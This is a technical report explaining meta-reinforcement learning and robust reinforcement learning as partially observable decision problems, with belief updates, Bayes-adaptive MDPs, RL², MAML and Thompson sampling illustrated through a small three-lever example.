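# Meta-reinforcement learning and robust reinforcement learning as partially observable decision problems

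## Decision processes, hidden state and beliefs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the numerical rewards it receives after its actions. Most of the theory assumes that the agent faces one fixed problem and sees everything relevant about its situation. Two lines of research drop this assumption. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Robust reinforcement learning seeks behaviour that performs well in the worst case when the agent's model of the world is wrong. In both, the agent doesn't know something that determines the effects or rewards of its actions. In meta-reinforcement learning, it doesn't know which task it faces, and in robust reinforcement learning, it doesn't know which of several candidate models is true.

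The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the usual formalism for decisions made without knowing a relevant fact. It goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) lists meta-reinforcement learning and robust reinforcement learning as special cases of POMDPs.

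### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$, where $S$ is a set of states and $A$ a set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The process is called Markov because neither function depends on how the agent reached $s$. The agent sees $s$ before it acts. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes this as the assumption that the agent may be very unsure what its action will do, but is never unsure of its current state.

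An episode is one run of the process, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps in it. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With a finite horizon $\gamma$ can equal 1, which gives a plain sum. With an infinite horizon it has to be smaller, or the sum may not converge. One can also read $\gamma$ as a survival probability: the expected return is the same if rewards keep their full value but the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected return.

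A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation (in an MDP, the current state), while a history-dependent policy may use all past observations, actions and rewards. A deterministic policy chooses actions without randomness, while a stochastic policy samples an action at each step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) defines a mixed policy as a probability distribution over deterministic history-dependent policies. The agent draws one of these policies before the episode starts and follows it throughout.

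In an MDP, memory buys nothing: some memoryless deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy, from every starting state. The lecture *The Fundamental Theorem* proves this for finite MDPs with discounting, and the argument is worth having because one can point to the exact step that breaks when the agent cannot see the state. Take any policy, however elaborate its use of the past, and a distribution over starting states. Add up the discounted probabilities with which the policy takes each action in each state:

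$$\nu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a).$$

The expected return equals $\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a) R(s,a)$, so two policies with the same $\nu$ earn the same. For any policy with memory, we can build a memoryless policy that plays $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')$, the same proportions as the original policy over its whole run. Algebra shows that the two policies have the same $\nu$, so a memoryless policy can earn whatever a policy with memory can earn from a given start. The rest of the proof shows that a single policy is best from all starts. In each state, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected discounted optimal value of the next state.

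When the horizon is finite, the best action often depends on how many steps are left, so the state has to include that number.

### What hidden state changes

A POMDP adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. It also needs a distribution $b_0$ over initial states. The full tuple is $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O, b_0, \gamma, H)$. The underlying process is still an MDP, but the agent sees only $o$, not the state. An MDP is the special case where $o$ reveals $s$.

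The proof above fails at the construction of the memoryless policy, because that policy's action probabilities depend on $s$ and the agent observes only $o$. If two states produce the same observation, a memoryless policy must use the same probabilities in both, so in general no such policy reproduces $\nu$.

When an agent cannot tell states apart, the loss in return can be arbitrarily large, according to Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Their example has two states, two actions and a single observation. The states can be pictured as two identical-looking rooms side by side. In the west room, going east moves the agent to the other room and gives a reward of $R$, while going west runs it into the wall and gives a reward of $-R$. In the east room, the directions are swapped. An agent that could see which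 room it was in would collect $R$ at every step, for a return of 10 when $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

A deterministic memoryless policy can only be "always east" or "always west". At best it collects one reward and then hits the wall forever, for a return of $1 - 9 = -8$. Tossing a fair coin at every step raises the expected return to 0, so the best memoryless policy in a POMDP may have to be stochastic, which is never necessary in an MDP. Alternating between east and west does better still. At worst the agent hits the wall once and then collects a reward at every step, for a return of $-1 + 9 = 8$. But to alternate, the agent must remember at least whether the step number is odd or even. All these gaps scale with $R$, so confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

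The same example shows why the definitions distinguish stochastic from mixed policies. If the agent tosses its coin only once, before the episode, and then always goes in the direction that came up, its expected return is $-9$, compared with 0 if it tosses the coin at every step. By Kuhn's theorem from game theory, an agent that remembers its full past can match any mixed policy with a stochastic history-dependent one, and vice versa, at least over a finite horizon.

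Hidden state also changes what "optimal" can mean. Singh and colleagues give a second example, with a single decision, where making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so no memoryless policy is best for both. The best policy in an MDP can be defined without specifying where the agent starts, but in a POMDP it generally depends on the initial probabilities of the hidden states. Someone has to supply those probabilities or find a way to do without them.

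### Beliefs in place of histories

A history grows with every step, which makes it an awkward thing to base decisions on. The standard remedy is the belief $b$, a probability distribution over hidden states given the prior $b_0$ and everything the agent has observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)} .$$

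The sum gives the predicted probability of each state the process could have moved to. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells, in which the third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, but the agent stays put if there is a wall in the way. The agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with probability 1/3 each. When it tries to move east, the prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067 for cell 1, 0.3 for cell 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for cell 4. The agent then observes that it is not at the goal, and ruling out the goal and rescaling gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second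 move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, even though all its observations have been the same.

For the problems in this report the rule gets simpler. There the hidden part of the state is usually a label $m$ that says which environment is in force, and it stays the same for the whole episode. Nothing about $m$ needs predicting. If $s$ is the visible part of the state and $x$ is everything the agent sees after acting, rewards included, then

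$$b'(m) = \frac{b(m)\, \Pr(x \mid m, s, a)}{\sum_{m'} b(m')\, \Pr(x \mid m', s, a)} .$$

Whether the agent gets to see its rewards matters a lot here, since in some problems they are the only evidence about $m$.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail about the past would improve its predictions or raise its expected return. The single most probable state is not enough, because it leaves out how uncertain the agent is. A robot that is probably on the fourth floor but could well be on the seventh may benefit from looking for a sign on the wall, which it would have no reason to do if it were certain of its floor.

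This turns the POMDP into a fully observed problem, the belief MDP. Its states are the beliefs, and its actions are those of the original problem. Its transition probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. The probability that action $a$ leads from $b$ to $b'$ is the total probability of the observations that would produce $b'$. The reward for taking $a$ at belief $b$ is $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$. An optimal policy for the belief MDP, together with the correct belief update, is optimal for the POMDP. Memoryless policies are therefore enough again, as long as they act on the current belief. However, the belief space is continuous even if the original problem has only two states.

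The reward function $\rho$ gives the true expected reward when the agent computes its belief from a correct model, because $b(s)$ is then the true probability of being in $s$ given what the agent has seen. Kaelbling and colleagues use this argument to answer the worry that $\rho$ rewards the agent just for believing that it is in a good state. The argument depends entirely on the model and the prior being correct, and robust reinforcement learning is meant for cases where the model may be wrong.

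Any action in a POMDP may yield reward, change the state and give the agent information, so there is no special category of actions for gathering information. The expected return accounts for all three effects, and exploration therefore needs no separate bonus. An optimal policy explores to the extent that what it learns is expected to increase reward before the episode ends.

### Why the optimal value is convex

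In the two-room example with $R = 1$, two steps to go and no discounting, let $b$ be the probability that the agent starts in the west room. Going east always leaves the agent in the east room and going west always leaves it in the west room, so it knows where it is after one move, and only four plans matter. Each plan's expected return is a straight line when plotted against $b$ from 0 to 1. "East, then west" returns 2 from the west room and 0 from the east room, which gives the line $2b$. "West, then east" gives the line $2(1-b)$. "East twice" returns 0 from the west room and $-2$ from the east room, and "west twice" returns $-2$ and 0 respectively. The lines for these last two plans are never above the other two, so both plans can be ignored.

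The best achievable return at each $b$ is the height of the highest line there. It is 2 at either end, where the agent knows the room, and falls to 1 in the middle. The graph is a V, which is convex because the maximum of any set of straight lines is convex.

Nothing in this depends on the details of the example. A policy cannot read the hidden state, so it is one and the same policy at both ends of the axis, and its expected return in between is a weighted average:

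$$V^{\pi}(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, V^{\pi}(s), \qquad V^{*}(b) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(b).$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the hidden state starts at $s$. With more than two hidden states, the lines become planes or hyperplanes. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that with finitely many steps left, the optimal value is convex and made up of finitely many flat pieces. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* that for an infinite horizon with discounting, finitely many such pieces can still approximate the optimal value as closely as desired.

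Because the optimal value is convex in the belief, it never lies above the straight line between its two ends, so free information about the hidden state never hurts an agent that has the right model and maximizes its expected return. At $b = 1/2$, for example, the agent can expect a return of 1. If it learned the room before moving, it could expect 2, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of return for that information.

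### The three-lever problem

The rest of the report uses one small example. An agent has three levers, A, B and S, and pulls one at each of two steps, with no discounting. The agent is in one of two environments, which stays the same for both steps. After each pull, it sees only the reward.

| Lever | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 |

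In the POMDP, the hidden state is the environment's label. One pull of A or B reveals the environment, because the reward from each differs between the two environments, and the belief becomes 0 or 1. S always gives a reward of 0.6, so pulling it doesn't change the belief. An agent that couldn't remember its first reward would have to choose both pulls in advance. If it chose A twice, it would get a total reward of 2 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2.

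Counting every way of choosing the second lever in response to the first reward, there are 21 deterministic history-dependent policies. Only three deserve attention, since each of the other 18 does no better in either environment than one of these:

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A-first: pull A, switch to B if A pays nothing | 2 | 0.8 |
| B-first: pull B, switch to A if B pays nothing | 1 | 1.6 |
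| S twice | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each row gives the two ends of a straight line in the kind of picture drawn above. Which policy is best depends on how one combines the two numbers in a row, and Ni and colleagues set the two main ways of doing this side by side. Writing $V^{\pi}_m$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$, the average-case and worst-case objectives are

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_m b_0(m)\, V^{\pi}_m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi} \min_{m} V^{\pi}_m .$$

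The average is the height of each line at $b_0$, a prior over environments, and it suits a designer who knows how often each task comes up. The worst case is the height of each line's lower end, so it requires only a list of environments. Bovy and colleagues (2025) motivate it with the conservation of endangered birds, where experts may disagree about the dynamics and the planner does not want to rank one expert above another.

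The agent has the same available actions and lacks the same information under both objectives. The objectives differ in whether the agent should maximize its average return over environments, as in meta-reinforcement learning, or its return in the worst case, as in robust reinforcement learning.

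## Meta-reinforcement learning as a decision problem with a hidden task

Meta-reinforcement learning maximizes the average-case objective, but most of its literature describes it in terms of learning rather than hidden state. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines it as using machine learning to produce part or all of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Such an algorithm takes data from one MDP and returns a policy for it, and people ordinarily design it by hand.

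### Inner and outer loops

Training starts from a distribution over tasks, each an MDP. The tasks usually share their states and actions and differ in their transitions, rewards or starting states. Within one task, an inner loop $f_\theta$ takes the data collected so far and returns the parameters of a policy, which then collects more data. An outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to increase the average reward, across tasks, of the policies the inner loop produces.

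*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. Steering and braking work much the same on every track, so the agent can learn them once, in the outer loop. But it has to drive on each track to find out how slippery that track is.

The agent may get several episodes in the same task, and such a series is a trial. If a trial has $N$ episodes and $G_k$ is the return of episode $k$, the objective is

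$$J(\theta) = \sum_m b_0(m)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=K+1}^{N} G_k \;\Big|\; f_\theta, m \right],$$

where $b_0(m)$ is the probability of task $m$ and $K$ is the number of free episodes at the start, whose returns don't count. A robot cook that learns its way around a customer's kitchen has $K = 0$, because every broken plate matters. With $K > 0$ the agent can take more risks early on.

### The reduction

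We turn this into a POMDP by adding the task's identity to the state. We first consider a trial with a single episode. Let $P_m(s', r \mid s, a)$ be the probability that in task $m$, action $a$ in state $s$ yields reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and let $\nu_m$ be the distribution of the first state.

The state of the POMDP is the pair $(m, s)$, with initial probability $b_0(m)\,\nu_m(s)$. After action $a$, the state changes from $(m,s)$ to $(m,s')$ with the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in task $m$, and the task stays fixed. The agent observes $s'$ and $r$ but never $m$.

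Now take any policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from the history $h_t$ of everything observed and done before step $t$. The probability that this POMDP produces the task $m$ together with a particular full history $h$ is

$$\Pr(m, h) = b_0(m)\,\nu_m(s_1) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P_m(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Everything after $b_0(m)$ is the probability of $h$ when $\pi$ runs in the ordinary MDP $m$. Multiplying by the return $G(h)$ and summing over histories and then tasks gives

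$$\sum_{m,h} \Pr(m,h)\, G(h) = \sum_m b_0(m)\, V^{\pi}_m .$$

The left side is the expected return in the POMDP and the right side is the average return across tasks. They are equal for every $\pi$, so the same policies maximize both.

The inner loop maps data to policy parameters, and the policy maps the current state to action probabilities. Together they map a history to action probabilities, so the pair is a single history-dependent policy. The same is true of any learning algorithm that sees only its own experience of the task. The best possible adaptive learner is therefore the optimal history-dependent policy of this POMDP. If $f_\theta$ cannot represent every function of the history, the outer loop searches a smaller class of policies, which may not contain the optimal one.

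When the first $K$ episodes are free, the state also has to include the episode number, and rewards from those episodes don't count toward the return, although the agent still observes them.

In POMDPs, the policy often receives only the observation $o$, and giving it rewards as well is not standard. Beck and colleagues put the last reward into the observation. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, keep it out of the observation but let the policy depend on past rewards. For a policy with full memory, the two conventions are equivalent. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payout rates. When they removed only the reward from its inputs, its performance fell to chance.

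### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Humplik and colleagues state the equivalence most explicitly. They describe an optimal agent that starts without knowing the task as one that maximizes reward in a POMDP whose only unobserved state is the task specification. Learning a task quickly then means inferring which task it is.

The posterior over tasks follows from the formula for $\Pr(m,h)$. The factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ are the same for every $m$, because the policy cannot see $m$, so they cancel:

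$$b_t(m) \;\propto\; b_0(m)\,\nu_m(s_1) \prod_{i<t} P_m(s_{i+1}, r_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Two agents with the same history and the same prior hold the same belief, even if they chose their actions differently. Humplik and colleagues therefore use data from older versions of the agent to train a network that estimates the belief. Getting the training labels takes almost no extra work, because the designer's simulator picked the task. The task's label is an exact sample from the posterior given the history, so a flexible enough network that learns to predict the label approximates that posterior.

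Adding the belief to the visible state gives a fully observed problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. It is the belief MDP of the previous section for the case where, as *VariBAD* (2019) notes, the hidden part stays constant for the whole task. Its optimal value satisfies

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} \Big( \sum_m b(m)\, P_m(s', r \mid s,a) \Big) \big[\, r + \gamma V^*(s', b') \,\big],$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief and, with a finite horizon, $s$ includes the number of steps left. A policy that attains this maximum is Bayes-optimal.

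The construction is older than the term meta-reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) traces it to Feldbaum's 1961 work on dual control, the problem of steering a system while still learning its parameters. *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto) traces it to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959, who paired the physical state with an "information pattern" summarizing what the past implies about the dynamics. The pair is known as a hyperstate. *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), the dissertation that most later work cites for the Bayes-adaptive MDP, called the search for an optimal learning strategy "a sort of meta-problem". It defined optimality relative to a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to meet, which is the meta-reinforcement learning objective that neural networks made popular fourteen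 years later.

In this older work, the unknown is usually the full table of transition probabilities rather than a label from a short list. Duff and Barto describe a process with two states and two actions, where each action either leaves the state unchanged or switches it. For each of the four state-action pairs, the agent counts how often it has seen each outcome, starting with one imaginary observation of each, so it initially expects a switch with probability 1/2. After seeing the action leave the state unchanged once, it expects a switch with probability 1/3. These counts are the belief, and updating them takes one addition. Planning is much harder because each possible outcome leads to a different set of counts, so the tree of hyperstates to examine grows exponentially with the horizon.

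In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the designer writes down a prior over tasks and the agent updates it explicitly. Beck and colleagues consider this tractable only in simple domains or with strong approximations. Meta-reinforcement learning needs only samples from the prior. For example, the designer can generate a thousand random mazes without a formula for the probability of any of them.

### The three-lever problem at a uniform prior

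Suppose each of the two environments has probability 1/2. With one pull left, an agent that gives environment 1 the probability $b$ expects $b$ from lever A, $0.8(1-b)$ from B and 0.6 from S. The value of the last pull is the largest of these: 1 if the agent knows it is in environment 1, 0.8 if it knows it is in environment 2, and 0.6 if it is still at $b = 1/2$. Working backwards gives the value of each first pull:

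| First lever | Expected reward now | Expected value of second pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The Bayes-optimal policy pulls A first and has an expected return of 1.4. Compared with pulling S first, it earns 0.1 less on the first pull but 0.3 more on the second, because the agent then knows which task it is in. If the reward from the first pull didn't count, starting with A or B would give the same expected return of 0.9, and starting with S would give less.

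For a memoryless policy, each pull has an expected reward of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.6, so the best it can do is play S twice, for an expected return of 1.2. This assumes that the policy acts on the visible state alone. If the observation also includes the last reward, as in the version of Beck and colleagues, a policy that uses only the current observation can play A-first, because this problem requires remembering only one reward. In longer problems, the last reward is rarely enough.

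An agent can also have perfect memory and a correct belief and still earn 1.2. Duff and Barto discuss a heuristic from 1965 in which the agent replaces every unknown quantity with its current expected value, acts optimally for the resulting model, and then updates its estimates. Here, an agent following the heuristic compares expected values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, pulls S, learns nothing, and pulls S again. Duff and Barto quote the inventors' warning that a policy that looked bad at the start may be very good, but the agent may never collect the information that would reveal it.

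The oracle policy, which knows the environment, earns 2 in environment 1 and 1.6 in environment 2, or 1.8 on average. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states that, in general, the expected performance of the Bayes-optimal policy never exceeds that of the policy that knows the model. Here, not knowing the environment lowers the average reward by 0.4. All of this loss comes from the first pull in environment 2, where A gives no reward and B would have given 0.8.

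A good agent infers its task only when doing so raises its expected return. If S gave a reward of 0.95 in both environments, pulling S twice would give an expected return of 1.9, compared with 1.475 for starting with A and then choosing the best lever. The optimal agent would therefore pull S twice and learn nothing about which environment it was in.

### Trials of several episodes

In most applications an agent gets more than one attempt. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) train a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step, on trials of several episodes in the same MDP. At each step, the network receives the state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that shows whether an episode has just ended. The visible state resets between episodes, but the memory resets only when a new trial begins with a new MDP. The network is trained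 to maximize the total reward over the trial.

In the POMDP, the whole trial is one episode. When an episode of the underlying MDP ends, the visible state resets to a new starting state, but $m$ stays the same. Wiping the memory at that point would reset the belief to $b_0$. If the two pulls in the three-lever problem were separate episodes, an agent that wiped its memory between them would be back at 1.2. Wang and colleagues proposed nearly the same method in the same month, but they use "episode" for a full run in one task, with the memory reset at the start. Duan and colleagues call this a trial.

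Summing reward over the trial can make it worthwhile for the agent to explore in early episodes, because what it learns helps in later ones. Duan and colleagues also test the method on random mazes with a hidden target, where the maze and the target stay fixed for the trial. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and then go straight to the target in later ones. An agent trained to maximize each episode's return separately would not be rewarded for searching in one episode to help the next. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so each task is itself a POMDP. The reduction still holds, but the belief must also cover the hidden part of the state within each task.

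After training, the network's weights stay fixed and all learning takes place in its memory. The slow algorithm that trained the weights and the fast one that runs in memory can be quite different. Duan and colleagues compare the fast one with hand-designed methods on bandit problems, where each lever gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, RL² collects 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is Bayes-optimal for infinite discounted problems. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² collects 438.9 against 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate its choices, so the network had enough memory, but the reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find the better policy.

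Results on random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions follow the same pattern. Over 10 episodes, RL² earns 156.2 and the best competing method earns 150.2. But over 100 episodes, RL² earns 1,913.7 and the best competitor earns 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² does better in short trials because it starts exploiting sooner. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the dynamics well, so an algorithm designed to perform well in the long run explores too much.

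The reduction identifies the policy that training should find but does not guarantee that training will find it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for finding it: the network must be expressive enough, and the optimization must reach the global optimum.

### Where gradient-based adaptation fits

Not every inner loop is a memory. Finn and colleagues' Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) uses ordinary gradient steps to adapt and learns only the starting point. The agent enters a task with parameters $\phi_0$, collects a batch of episodes $D$, and takes a step

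$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(D, \phi_0),$$

where $\hat{J}$ estimates the return from the batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. The outer loop adjusts $\phi_0$ so that the policy with parameters $\phi_1$ does well on average. To do so it differentiates through the gradient step itself, which involves second derivatives, though a cheaper version leaves these out.

In the POMDP, this is a restricted kind of history-dependent policy. During the first batch, the agent acts according to $\phi_0$ whatever happens. After that, the past affects its actions only through the gradient. MAML therefore cannot adapt within an episode. The outer loop typically counts only the returns after adaptation, which corresponds to $K > 0$, so it does not penalize poor returns in the first batch.

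The three-lever problem shows how much the restriction can matter. Suppose each pull is an episode and the agent adapts after one pull, using the simplest gradient estimate, which multiplies the reward by the direction that makes the chosen lever more likely. If the agent pulls A and gets 0, the estimated gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. A-first requires a switch to B after that observation, so no choice of $\phi_0$ produces it. Subtracting a constant between 0 and 1 from the reward, a common modification, fixes this without adding any information to the history. A zero reward then pushes the policy away from A, and a suitable $\phi_0$ comes close to A-first.

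The restriction also has an advantage. A gradient step is a general-purpose way of improving a policy, so under some conditions MAML can learn tasks outside its training distribution. Beck and colleagues contrast this with RL², which directly approximates the Bayes-optimal policy but may generalize poorly to such tasks.

### Neighbouring problems

A family of MDPs with a shared state space also goes by several other names. The settings they describe differ mainly in what the agent observes about the task and how the task is determined.

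| Problem | Does the agent see the task? | What the tasks look like | How the task comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | Yes | Often a finite list | Drawn from a distribution |
| Contextual MDP | Either | One MDP for each context | By any rule, including an adversary's choice |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | No | One MDP for each setting of some hidden numbers | Usually a prior over those numbers |
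| Latent MDP | No | A finite list of $M$ MDPs | Drawn with fixed weights each episode |

In multi-task learning the label $m$ is part of the observation, so the problem is an ordinary MDP and a memoryless policy is enough. In the three-lever problem, such a policy earns the oracle's 1.8. Beck and colleagues call this an easier version of meta-reinforcement learning, except when the label is an arbitrary index. In that case an agent can't infer the task from a new index, whereas a meta-learner can still learn about it from the rewards.

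*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) considers a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location and device. The website may know this context or may have to infer it from the pages a visitor opens. The paper's definition keeps the context fixed for the whole visit. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) generalizes the definition to contexts that change during an episode, so the belief update needs a prediction step again.

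*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes tasks by hidden numbers, such as the slipperiness of a track, so what the agent learns about one task can carry over to similar ones. In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020), the hidden numbers determine rewards as well as dynamics.

The latent MDP is this reduction with a finite list of tasks. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, define it by the $M$ MDPs and their weights, and they list five earlier names for the same model. They also note that the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of the optimal return when rewards are never negative. This holds because the oracle's average return is a sum of $M$ terms, one for each task's weighted return, and the largest term is at least $1/M$ of the sum. The optimal policy for that one task is memoryless, and playing it in every task earns at least that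 term. In the three-lever example, this policy always pulls A and earns 1 on average, just above half of the oracle's 1.8.

### Is the reduction too general to be useful?

Almost any decision problem can be written as a POMDP by putting enough into the hidden state, so one might conclude that calling meta-reinforcement learning a POMDP is uninformative. Hallak and colleagues consider POMDPs too general and complex to capture what is specific about a fixed hidden context. Kwon and colleagues call the full generality "overkill" for many important problems, because methods for general POMDPs don't exploit the special structure of those problems.

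This is a good argument against handing the problem to a general POMDP solver. It is a weaker argument against the reduction, which places meta-reinforcement learning in a small subclass of POMDPs. Since the agent sees $s$, its belief covers only the tasks. With 10 levels of slipperiness and 1,000 visible states, the belief has 9 free numbers, whereas a belief over all pairs of task and state would have 9,999. Since $m$ never changes, the posterior is a product with one factor for each transition, so the order of the transitions doesn't matter. Neither is true of the corridor in the previous section, where the agent's position is hidden and changes with every move. The $1/M$ guarantee also depends on the task staying fixed.

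The reduction does not cover some methods that Beck and colleagues count as meta-reinforcement learning, which improve a learning algorithm while it trains on a single task. With only one task, $m$ has one possible value, so nothing about the task is hidden in the sense used here. The POMDP becomes the original MDP, whose optimal policy does not need to involve learning. These methods make the computation that finds the policy more efficient, but the reduction does not model that computation.

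### Where the prior comes from

The more serious objection is that the prior $b_0$ is whatever distribution of tasks the designer trained on, whereas a prior in Bayesian statistics is supposed to express what someone knows. Humplik and colleagues say plainly that the researcher usually designs this distribution. "Bayes-optimal" therefore means optimal for the designer's collection of simulators. Hallak and colleagues avoid assuming any distribution over contexts, partly because the contexts may come from an adversary.

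The effect of a wrong prior depends on the kind of error. Suppose the designer's simulator produces environment 1 only 30% of the time. B-first is then optimal, earning 1.42 on average against 1.16 for A-first. If the two environments are actually equally common, the agent earns 1.3 on average instead of the 1.4 it would earn with A-first. The loss is small because the first pull reveals the environment, after which the prior stops mattering. In general, a prior with the wrong proportions does the most damage when episodes are short or evidence is weak.

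Leaving a task out of the prior is worse. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so a task that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. Suppose there is a third environment in which A and B both give a reward of 0 and S still gives 0.6. An agent trained only on the first two environments pulls A, gets 0, concludes with certainty that it is in environment 2, and pulls B. Its total reward is 0, whereas pulling S twice would have given it 1.2.

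A trained network need not follow Bayes' rule outside its training distribution, and it might do better or worse than if it did. If a history has probability zero under every training task, it contributes nothing to the expected return $J$ under any policy, so changing what the agent does after that history leaves $J$ unchanged. For instance, after a reward of 0.5 from lever A, any second pull is compatible with being Bayes-optimal. A real agent's choice then depends on how its network generalizes. Wang and colleagues found that their agents generalized to related bandit distributions to some extent, but the optimality argument cannot explain this because it covers only the training distribution.

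## Optimal behaviour under task uncertainty, and whether training produces it

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when what it learns should raise its later reward by more than the immediate reward it gives up. How much it explores therefore depends on how long it has left. In the three-lever problem, it starts with A when it has two pulls, but with only one it would choose S because it would have no chance to use what it learned.

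Finding such a policy means planning over beliefs, which is intractable for all but the smallest problems. A common shortcut is Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, which dates from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its belief, acts as if it were the true one, updates its belief, and after a while draws again. It only has to solve ordinary MDPs. It explores because, while it is uncertain, it draws different environments and so tries different actions.

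### What Thompson sampling loses

In the three-lever problem, a Thompson sampler is equally likely to draw environment 1 and pull A or draw environment 2 and pull B. Either lever reveals the environment, so if the agent draws again before the second pull, it picks the right lever. If it draws only once per episode, it keeps pulling its first lever whatever happens. The table gives the expected returns for this problem and for the variant from the previous section in which S gives a reward of 0.95.

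| Rule | Return if S pays 0.6 | Return if S pays 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw before each pull | 1.35 | 1.575 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw for both pulls | 0.9 | 1.45 |

When S gives a reward of 0.95, exploring loses more expected reward than it gains, but the Thompson sampler still tries A whenever it draws environment 1, risking 0.95 to gain at most 0.05 per pull.

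Thompson sampling can also explore too little, because it only chooses actions that are best in some environment, however much another action would reveal. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) use a bandit with 11 levers to show this in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. One of the first ten levers is the target and pays 5, while the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the target's number (0.3 if the target is lever 3), so one pull identifies the target, but Thompson sampling never pulls it because it never pays more than 1.

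The eleventh lever is not the best lever in any environment, so a Thompson sampler never pulls it. If all ten targets are equally likely, the sampler tries the first ten levers in random order until it finds the target, making 4.5 wrong pulls on average and 9 at worst. If the Bayes-optimal agent has at least two pulls, it pulls the eleventh lever once to identify the target and then stays on the target. Each wrong pull loses 4 in reward, so Thompson sampling loses 18 on average, whereas the one informative pull loses 4.45.

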